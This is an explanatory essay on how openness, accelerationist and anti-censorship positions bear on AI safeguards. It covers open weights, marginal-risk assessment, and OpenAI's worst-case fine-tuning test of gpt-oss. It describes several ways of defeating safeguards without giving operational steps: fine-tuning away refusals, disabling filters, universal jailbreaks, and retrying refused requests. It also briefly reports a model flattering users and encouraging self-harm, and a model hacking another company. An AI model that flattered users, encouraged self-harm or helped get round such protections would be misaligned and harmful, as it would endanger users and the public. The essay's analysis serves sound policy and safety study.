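# Openness, accelerationism and anti-censorship as reasons for rejecting AI safeguards

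## What counts as a safeguard, and when does an ideology rule one out?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines a safeguard as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Developers, regulators and others use safeguards. A developer may, for example, train a chatbot to refuse requests for weapon recipes, or close the accounts of people who misuse it. Some developers and investors reject particular safeguards on principle, because they believe that anyone should be able to download and alter a capable model, that nobody should slow technological progress, or that filtering a model's answers is censorship. Because safeguards differ so much, a principle that rules out one may not rule out another.

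A developer can reject one safeguard on principle and still be open to others. Testers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, judged that the company's Muse Spark model likely reached their "high risk" category for chemistry and biology before they added protections. For a model like this, an adviser might propose three safeguards: keeping it on the company's servers, where staff can check who uses it; delaying its release for six months of further tests; and training it to refuse detailed questions about pathogens. A developer committed to openness would reject the servers but could accept the delay and the refusals. One who wants AI to advance as fast as possible would object to the delay but may not mind the servers. One who regards refusals as censorship would object to the training but could accept the other two safeguards.

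### Open weights, open source and closed models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model has open weights if anyone can download those numbers, run the model on their own machines and modify it. The training data and code may stay private, and usually do. People can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host, such as a chat application or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Some developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the customers never receive the weights.

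Open source is a stricter standard. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires the freedom to use, study, share and modify a system. To meet it, InfoQ (2024) reported, a developer must provide the parameters, the complete code for data processing and training, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. According to Bengio and colleagues, Meta's Llama models fall short because their licence is restrictive and Meta published the code for running them but not for training them. Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that Meta released in August 2026, comes closer. It has a standard permissive licence, Apache 2.0, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. But users still do not get everything that went into it, as The Nightly noted in *What you need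 to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*.

Control over a model depends only on who has the weights, because the developer cannot take them back once outsiders have them. Scrutiny also depends on the training data, because outsiders who have only the weights can test how the model behaves but cannot inspect what the developer removed from the data before training. The European Union's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks, TechCentral.ie reported, so a company can benefit legally from using the label "open source" loosely. The Open Source Initiative uses the term "openwashing" for calling a model open source when its licence restricts the accepted freedoms.

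### Four families of safeguard

Researchers often sort safeguards by the stage of a model's life when they apply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), for instance, covers training data curation, training, evaluation, deployment and subsequent monitoring. To work out which safeguards a principle rules out, it is more useful to sort them into four families by where the protection is located and who can remove it.

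- Model-level safeguards sit in the weights. A developer can filter hazardous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training data so that the model never learns from it. Or the developer can use refusal training: people rate the model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they preferred, including a "no" to someone who asks for a nerve agent. These protections go along with every copy of the model, though anyone who has a copy can try to train them away.
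- System-level safeguards sit around the model. A separate program can screen each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Staff can check customers' identities, watch for patterns of abuse and ban accounts. All of this needs an operator between the user and the model.
- Release decisions settle whether, when and to whom a developer makes a model available, usually after tests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how the Chinese developer Z.AI handled its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners examined it first in controlled settings, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. A developer can also withhold a model for good, which is what *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends for any model that nobody can release safely.
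- External obligations are duties that a developer owes to outsiders: an audit, a disclosure to a regulator, a licence, liability for damage. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires developers to share information about certain risks. A developer can switch off its own filter on a bad day, but it cannot repeal a statute.

One product usually combines several of these safeguards. Meta credits Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails around the model. If a company publishes the weights of such a model, they retain the effects of the filtering and training but don't include the guardrails, which run on the company's servers. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the downloadable version, Muse Spark Open, extra safety training because others can modify and deploy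 it on their own.

Some protections don't involve the model or its developer. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile vaccines. Bengio and colleagues call this societal resilience. It falls outside the four families but comes up often in these disputes, because people who reject a safeguard on a model tend to be asked what they would do instead.

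A safety framework is a document in which a developer says in advance which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. The developer may promise to strengthen safeguards, withhold the model from release or halt development. Bengio and colleagues describe these promises as if-then commitments and count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The details vary a good deal. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks. Under version 1.1 of Meta's framework, the company would release a "moderate" model with appropriate mitigations, withhold a "high" one and stop developing a "critical" one. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control over the system.

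A company may still release a model that could pose a "high" risk without safeguards if it judges that safeguards reduce the risk enough. In July 2026, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1, without mitigations, met the "high risk" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity (Meta, 2026). It added several layers of protection, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", and released the model. A rating that relies on filters on the company's server is a poor guide to the risk from a copy on somebody's own computer. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to measure what a capable outsider could extract after fine-tuning. Companies also write their own frameworks and can change them, and Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance.

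### Excluded, opposed, tolerated, favoured

Four verdicts describe how a position affects a safeguard. A safeguard is "excluded" if nobody can act on the position and also have the safeguard. It is "opposed" if it remains possible but the position's holders condemn it, "tolerated" if they permit it, and "favoured" if they call for it.

Releasing a model's weights rules out account bans for the downloaded copies, even if the developer supports such bans. When a developer catches a customer using a hosted model to work on a pathogen, it closes the account and the customer loses the model. If that customer has downloaded the weights, there is no account to close, and the developer never learns of the request. The developer can still ban people from its own hosted service. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Sayash Kapoor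 and colleagues, lists the inability to withdraw access and the inability to monitor or moderate use among five distinctive properties of downloadable models. Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion about identity checks, API filters and oversight of deployment, which all depend on control of the interface between user and model. Their agreement carries some weight because staff of Z.AI, which publishes open weights itself, co-wrote their framework.

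Delay, by contrast, is compatible with a commitment to openness, as Z.AI showed when it waited with GLM-5.3 and then published the weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, still argues against delay. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he warns that any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month", could endanger American leadership in AI. That is a judgement about how much a lost month matters compared with the danger it might avert, and a reader can reject it without getting any fact about software wrong. Zuckerberg also allows that where American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking longer may produce safer solutions.

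A developer that has rejected release delays can change its mind and delay its next model, but one that has already published a model's weights cannot use account bans to control the copies in circulation.

Supporters of the same principle also differ over which safeguards they oppose. TechCentral.ie reported that Meta, which publishes open weights, refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The French company Mistral also publishes open weights, but Bengio and colleagues list it among the signatories, so openness alone cannot explain Meta's refusal.

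The milder verdicts are harder to tell apart. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg accepts that labs should keep working to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models, which is toleration or perhaps a little more. He plainly favours having labs give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that officials can prepare critical systems, and setting tighter limits on the production and distribution of harmful physical materials.

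### Who holds the three positions

Advocates of openness hold that people everywhere should be able to download, run and alter capable models, because wide distribution prevents power from being concentrated among a few and lets outsiders examine the technology. Prominent advocates include Zuckerberg, Mistral and Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has otherwise worked to destroy Meta's business model.

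Effective accelerationists believe that technological progress, especially in AI, should speed up and that markets should steer it. Their movement, also called "e/acc", got its name in 2022. The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start it, and the investor Marc Andreessen has publicly supported it.

Opponents of AI censorship believe that a developer imposes its opinions on users when it filters a model's answers or trains the model to decline lawful requests. Musk and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, are the best-known proponents of this view.

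One person can hold all three views. In the same essay for Meta, Zuckerberg defends open models, warns against slowing American labs, and complains that most labs treat alignment (the effort to make a model act on intended goals and values) as a way to enforce a centralised set of values. His example is a leading model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

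### Principle and other reasons

Developers often leave out safeguards for reasons unrelated to principle. They may doubt that a measure works. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get around refusals by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and a developer who gives up on refusal training for that reason should return to it if the training improves. Zuckerberg's preference for controls on physical materials partly reflects this kind of doubt, since he expects materials to be easier to control than the spread of knowledge. Other developers lack the staff. Filtering a huge training set is expensive and prone to error, and a small laboratory without a biologist will probably do it badly or skip it, but money and a few hires would solve that. Commercial objections fade once a safeguard no longer reduces sales or causes delays.

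An objection of principle remains after all these changes. A person who believes that refusals are censorship will like them no better, and if anything less, when they are cheap, competently staffed and impossible to evade.

In practice, ideological reasons are often mixed with commercial and practical ones. Zuckerberg argues against delay by citing individual freedom and national security, but also the great value of even a two-month lead in a fiercely competitive industry, which is at least partly a business reason. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta on AI, said that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

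A stated principle is good evidence of someone's public position but weak evidence of their motive. Fight for the Future called Zuckerberg's essay self-serving but, in the same statement, agreed with his defence of open source. The argument for openness does not become false because Meta may profit from it. Conduct is easier to check than motive. If a company calls filters censorship and then installs one, anyone can see the inconsistency without knowing what its executives wanted.

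## Why do open-weights advocates think that releasing a model makes the world safer?

Many advocates of open weights think the world is safer when many people hold capable models than when only a few companies do. They think this even though criminals can download a model's weights as easily as hospitals can, and the developer cannot take them back. They therefore deny that releasing a capable model gives up some safety in return for freedom or profit.

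Zuckerberg has argued this at length twice. He published his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, alongside Meta's Llama 3.1 model, and extended the case to superintelligence (AI beyond human capacity) in *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He sounded warier in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025).

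His case has four premises. Outsiders who can examine a model will find its faults. People with competing interests will check one another if they all have capable AI. Defenders will have more computing power than attackers. And concentrated control of AI is itself a grave danger.

### How the premises fit together

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg separates accidental harm, such as bad health advice from a chatbot, from deliberate misuse. He expects openness to reduce accidents because outsiders can find faults that the developer missed, as they do with open-source software. This claim has decent support. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that some safety research requires the weights, and that companies regularly retire closed models, which stops later researchers from repeating experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute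 (AISI), a government body that tests models, uses open weights for some of its safety research, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

The comparison with open-source software is weaker for repairs. Someone who finds a security hole in a program can publish a fix, and users upgrade because they want to be secure. If a developer is told that its model gives good advice on nerve agents, it can correct the next version, but the people who want that advice will keep the old one.

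The premise about competing interests starts with people disagreeing about what is good. Zuckerberg argues in Meta's essay that a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone. He would rather have many people and businesses, each with AI agents that pursue their own goals, hold one another in check, much as rival institutions do in a democracy. He expects the same arrangement to keep AI under human control. Control was already a practical problem for Meta, since one of its models had hacked another company days before the essay came out, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

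Zuckerberg's main argument about deliberate misuse is that armies, police forces and large companies have more computing power than criminals, so they can get more intelligence out of the same model. In 2024 he gave the example of Meta's social networks, where the company's larger AI systems catch attackers who run smaller ones. In 2026 he added that defenders will sometimes also have more advanced models.

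Meta's essay also describes how this advantage could disappear. Zuckerberg writes that an AI system that improved itself might get at least 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. At that ratio, a system with 1 per cent of the world's computing power would slightly outmatch everybody else combined. He argues that Meta and other companies must therefore build enough computing power to keep up with self-improving systems, while devoting most of it to people's own goals. That may be good advice, but it depends on how companies spend their money, and publishing weights does not make it happen.

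Open-weights advocates think that withholding a model is itself a risk because it concentrates control over AI. Zuckerberg says that, as far as control is concerned, the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 200 signatories, argues that intruders can breach closed models, that these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that each is a single point of failure if society depends on only a few of them. Kapoor and colleagues compare this risk with the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which threatened so many computers because most of them used Intel or ARM processors.

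Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, worries more about culture and politics. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, published a transcript of LeCun's speech at that year's UN Open Source Week. LeCun expects AI assistants to supply most of what people read and hear. He says every assistant has biases, so people need a choice of assistants for the same reason they need a choice of newspapers. He proposes that countries train an open model together, each keeping its data at home and exchanging only the parameters. Each country would then adapt the model to its own languages and values.

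Two of the premises are in tension. Zuckerberg wants a balance of power that favours individuals, but the defenders who are supposed to have the most computing power are largely states and big companies. An advantage that lets a government stop a terrorist also lets it overpower a dissident. Zuckerberg acknowledges the tension and wants private agents that even the service provider cannot inspect, but these would protect terrorists as well as dissidents.

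### The lawyer and the hacker

In one thought experiment from Meta's essay, the only person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when in the wrong. Zuckerberg argues that if everyone had such a lawyer, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation than the other.

This is persuasive because in court both sides know about the dispute, each can answer the other before anything happens, a judge decides, and the loser can often appeal. Even if everyone had the same model, a rich litigant could still buy more legal reasoning than a poor one, because Meta plans to offer free versions and sell additional computing power by auction. But the gap would probably be smaller than it is now.

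Zuckerberg then applies the reasoning to cybersecurity. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, they could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, they would use it to find and fix the security holes in their own systems. He cites Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, which used an open model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The episode supports him on two counts, since the attacking models came from a closed developer and the defending model was open.

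But a defender must fix a security flaw before an attacker uses it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He was answering Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who had said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Both may be right about different organisations, because Hugging Face employs engineers who can put a new model to work within hours, while many hospitals run old software that they cannot easily replace.

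Repairs can even help attackers. A report listed on *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes an experiment with Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3. The researchers gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Shipping fixes faster would give attackers less time, so the experiment doesn't refute Zuckerberg's prediction that AI will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure, but it does suggest that the years before then could be difficult.

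The thought experiment also compares only a world where one person has the superintelligent hacker with a world where everyone does, which leaves out the arrangement most closed developers use. A company can sell access to millions of people, check who they are, and give its strongest cybersecurity tools to defenders first. The company still holds a great deal of power, which is Zuckerberg's real complaint, but the imbalance of power is much smaller than if one person had the hacker.

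### Does the reasoning carry over to biology?

Software suits defenders because the same model can find a vulnerability, write the fix and test it, and a company can send the fix to its users overnight. A model may design a vaccine just as fast, but people still have to test it on volunteers, manufacture it and administer it.

Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, bases its main objection on this difference. In a statement of July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly weaponise a virus of pandemic potential with widely available materials. He writes that defending against it would take several years at best, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed COVID-19 vaccines into use. More computing power would help defenders design vaccines but would not help much with testing and manufacturing them,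 so Zuckerberg's third premise is much weaker here.

LeCun replies that an attack has slow physical stages too. He has argued that a recipe for a bioweapon is relatively easy to get, but that building the weapon is incredibly complicated, especially for someone who wants to survive. Kapoor and colleagues took a similar view in 2024, noting that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. They also cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for one.

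Models have improved at the practical skills that LeCun describes as the obstacle. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. This doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot could make a pathogen, since the novice would still need manual skill and the right equipment. But it makes the reassuring studies from early 2024 a poor guide to current models.

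In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg treats biology and chemistry separately from hacking and asks for "additional humility", because few precedents show how likely an attack is. He grants that the capabilities that help scientists design drugs could also help bad actors design harmful compounds, but notes that people have been able to synthesise such compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He writes that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "then we should adjust our strategy".

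His remark about motive is somewhat persuasive, since few people want to start a pandemic and a better model does not make more people want to. The historical record is weaker evidence because it comes from a time when the work was difficult, and the worry is that models will make it easier.

The promise to adjust is the weakest part of his case. Once the weights are public, a developer can be more careful only with the next model. That may be good enough if the first example is a failed attempt by an amateur, but it is too late if the first example is a pandemic.

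Zuckerberg's other proposals for biology, which include tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments, would help with both open and closed models. A government that had them in place would have less to fear from a release. But developers can carry out hardly any of them themselves, so a developer who relies on them is counting on work that others have yet to do.

### Marginal risk

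Advocates often respond to a frightening test result by asking what the attacker could have done without the model. In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg proposes comparing a model with what people can quickly find through a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues had worked out a fuller version in February of that year. They define marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open models compared with closed models, existing technology or some other baseline, and they assess it in six steps. One of their examples is using AI to find software vulnerabilities automatically.

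1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In the example, the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had free tools, some of which bombard a program with unusual inputs until it breaks, and they need only one hole while defenders must close all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations use several layers of protection, run the same tools on their own software, and pay outsiders who report holes.
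4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably spot such use, since honest security researchers make the same requests.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. Language models were already improving the tools that search for holes, and Google was using them to explain malicious code.
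6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The assessment takes for granted that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models will not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion when they applied the same steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open models had already demonstrably caused a lot of harm, anyone could adapt them to depict a particular person, and many ran on an ordinary laptop or phone.

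Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to seven earlier studies of the dangers of openness and found that six had left some of the analysis incomplete. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was one of the six. Kapoor and colleagues judged that its discussion of cyberattacks offered no evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong.

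A finding of low marginal risk isn't by itself a reason to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits and covers only dangers people have already thought of.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The answer to the cybersecurity example depends on what open models can do and what defenders have in the meantime. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, from January to May 2026. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months.

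In cybersecurity the lag seems to be somewhat longer. In July 2026, AISI tested two Chinese open models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI regards this second result as weaker evidence, and the simulated network had no active defenders. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate for cybersecurity is six to seven months, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing.

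These results change several of the 2024 answers. The evidence missing at the fourth step, that open models can do the work, now comes from tests, including the Firefox exploits, though these don't show that criminals have used the models. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, occasionally refused, AISI's testers simply tried again. Defenders have gained too, as Hugging Face showed. The assumption that defenders have better tools still holds, but only for about half a year for any given capability. The marginal cybersecurity risk of an open model that leads the field is probably no longer low.

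The marginal risk of releasing a model may be low if the model only matches others that are already available. Suppose a company is about to publish a model that is exactly as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. Attackers can already download GLM-5.3, so the company can truthfully report that its release adds little risk. But when a release does go beyond existing models, it raises the baseline, and the danger it added counts as already existing when later models are judged. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable measure of a single release, but it hides how much the danger grows over a series of them.

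Advocates and critics draw opposite conclusions from the lag between closed and open models. If open models will match today's best closed model within months, advocates can argue that restricting them achieves very little. AISI sees those months as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to repair their software before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards. Defenders have that time only because the best models stay closed for a while. If every leading lab published its weights on the first day, attackers would get the same capabilities as defenders at the same time.

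Half a year is a useful head start for a company that can repair its software in days, but it is of little use for developing a vaccine, which takes years. AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity figures to other fields, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer. It would have to be much longer to cover the time Amodei thinks a defence would need.

### Objections that remain, and the advocates' replies

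Both sides agree that a model's release cannot be undone. The letter that Microsoft published acknowledges that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories conclude that defenders need models of comparable strength, and that closed models can fail too. There is evidence for the point about closed models. The Next Web reported that the non-profit Far.ai had found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, a company can repair a closed model after such a discovery, but it cannot repair the copies of an open model that others already have. In SaferAI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that the testers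 could not finish the hacking benchmark.

Advocates can answer that concentrated power is also hard to undo. A company or government that alone controlled superintelligence might never give it up, and no one else would still be strong enough to force it to. If keeping models closed is likely to lead to this, then both open and closed release carry a permanent risk, and the question is which risk is more probable. The argument is strongest against a monopoly, and less convincing while several closed developers compete and the best open models trail them by only a few months.

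Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the letter came out after the Chinese open model Kimi K3 had startled American developers by approaching the performance of their best models. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. OpenAI signed, although two days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open models. Axios also noted that developers of closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Both sides could cite a later test by the British and American government institutes. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at offensive hacking, but it helped with such work without refusing, according to The Decoder.

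Anthropic does not ask for a ban. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says that barring American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He wants mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. His disagreement with the letter is narrower than the public quarrel suggested. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks tests should settle both questions. Failing a test would be harder for an open developer to deal with. A closed developer could put filters around the model and try again, while an open developer would have to retrain it, delay it or keep it back.

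LeCun thinks that people in industry and academia have greatly overstated the dangers of AI, and he compares restricting it to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He does support safety measures, and TechCentral.ie reported that he said at a trade fair in Paris, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He is confident partly because he has a low opinion of language models, which he says mostly store and repeat what people already know. He makes an exception for mathematics and coding, where a computer can check automatically whether an answer works. That exception covers much of hacking, because an attacker can also check automatically whether an exploit works.

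Someone can believe that concentrated power over AI is dangerous without wanting every model released. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski (2026) objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work on the most advanced AI. He also takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and rejects "openness at all costs". He asks for a research commons with enough resources to compete.

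### What Zuckerberg's essay favours and opposes

Zuckerberg's preferences follow from the four premises fairly closely. He favours measures that strengthen defenders or the American position:

- labs lend the government technical staff along with early access to training checkpoints, the unfinished versions of new models;
- labs commit engineers and other resources to protecting critical infrastructure, and help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems;
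- the United States keeps its export controls on advanced chips, to slow foreign labs;
- a company's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them.

Zuckerberg opposes most measures that restrict people's access to models. Meta's essay warns against most release delays, and against restricting the capabilities individuals can use unless this is truly required. It rejects both a fixed government review timetable for every model and limits on the use of foreign open models. It also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Amodei wants to stop industrial-scale distillation, though he and Zuckerberg agree about chips.

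Zuckerberg's support for export controls is in tension with the rest of his argument. He wants a balance of power among individuals and companies, but he wants the United States and its allies to have an advantage over rival nations, which he would deny the chips they need to catch up. He could reply that democracies, unlike authoritarian states, can be trusted with an advantage. But then safety depends on who holds power as well as how widely it is spread, and developers of closed models make a similar case for trusting themselves.

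A lab can help the police identify suspicious users only if it can see what users do. Meta promises a private mode in which even the company can't see this, and no lab can see what people do with a copy of the weights on a home computer.

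## Which safeguards stop working once the weights are public?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. In August the company published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which users later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Stephen Casper and colleagues compare the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. If gpt-oss had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines.

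Filters, bans and other safeguards that depend on the developer's control of the model stop working on downloaded copies. Refusal training and other protections in the weights last until somebody removes them, which may be easy or hard. The developer can still test the model and take other precautions before publishing the weights.

### Filters, account checks and monitoring

A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but it can't make anyone use them. Some developers already offer separate models that screen requests and answers, such as Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian. A hospital that runs an open model for its patients has good reason to switch such a filter on, but someone who wants help with a pathogen will leave it off. Casper and colleagues call these filters trivial to disable.

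A developer's account checks, usage monitoring and bans don't apply to downloaded copies. Companies that host an open model can use the same safeguards, and people without powerful computers may have no practical way to use a large model except through such a host. But each host decides how strict to be, and a customer banned by one can try another.

Researchers are working on partial substitutes for monitoring. A developer can mark a model's weights with a hidden pattern, or watermark, to recognise copies later. Other methods compare two sets of weights to check whether one model descends from the other. Researchers could use both approaches to track which models people modify and how far the modified versions spread. Neither works well at scale yet. Ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make some watermarks undetectable, and tracing the descent of every model on Hugging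 Face would take millions of comparisons. Even if these methods improve, they will only help researchers find out what people have done with a model, not prevent it.

### Patches, recall and protection against theft

Some people prefer a faulty model, and other users of an open model may not get round to installing a corrected version. Bengio and colleagues note that companies which build products on an open model inherit its flaws, so one uncorrected fault can appear in many products under different names.

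Recalling a model stops working more gradually than other safeguards. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. A determined person can still get the model if somebody has saved a copy or posted it elsewhere. Platforms can also remove versions modified for harmful purposes, but struggle to identify them among the huge number of models they host.

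Developers of closed models also have to guard the weights against theft, which serves no purpose once the weights are public. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so its weights attract everyone from amateur hackers to states. Bengio and colleagues report that data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers, though as of December 2025 they knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights.

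A developer that publishes most of its models still needs good security for each one until its weights are public. Someone who steals an unreleased model gets it before the developer has finished testing it, and perhaps before anyone has decided whether to release it. If the tests go badly and the developer withholds the model, it has to guard the weights for as long as they remain dangerous.

### Refusal training

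Anyone who has the weights can undo refusal training by training the model further. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several studies in which researchers did this cheaply. In one, researchers removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service its developer offered to customers, so closed models are vulnerable too. But unlike a developer who has released the weights, the operator of such a service can look for suspicious training examples and shut the service down if necessary.

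One skilled person can remove a model's refusals and share the altered version for everyone else to download. Users can therefore get a model without refusals even if they have neither the skill nor the motive to retrain one themselves, which Bengio and colleagues point out is true of most people. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

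Refusal training is still worth having in an open model because it reduces accidental harm. A person in distress who talks to a company's chatbot is safer if the underlying model refuses to encourage self-harm, and the company has no reason to remove that behaviour. But the company may weaken it by mistake, because several studies found that fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken refusals. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents should therefore retest its refusals.

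If an attacker can remove an open model's refusals, a developer that wants to show the model is safe from deliberate misuse has to show that it would be of little use to the attacker once the refusals are gone.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous the model could become if somebody deliberately made it as dangerous as possible. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they pointed out that these refusal rates describe only the released version, while a determined attacker will use an altered one.

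They imagined an attacker with technical experts and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. Playing this attacker, they removed almost all of the model's refusals, and its general abilities held up. They also trained versions of it to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking.

The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, with creating a known biological threat. The comparison with o3 gave some idea of how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528,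 Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), which gave an idea of its marginal risk.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the others. It generally scored a little higher than the open models, but on most of the tests at least one of them had already done about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped with further tests. On these, the altered model roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek's model. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and none of the models could complete an attack on the simulated networks without hints.

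Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI considered this conclusion when it decided to publish the weights.

The comparison with the other open models was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI didn't give them the same extra training as gpt-oss. It probably underestimated what an attacker could get out of them and so overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But the researchers may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools. They acknowledge that other methods might have brought out more. An attacker can also use the same weights years later with techniques that nobody had in August 2025. OpenAI designed the test, ran most of it and decided what to do about the result, although outside groups gave feedback.

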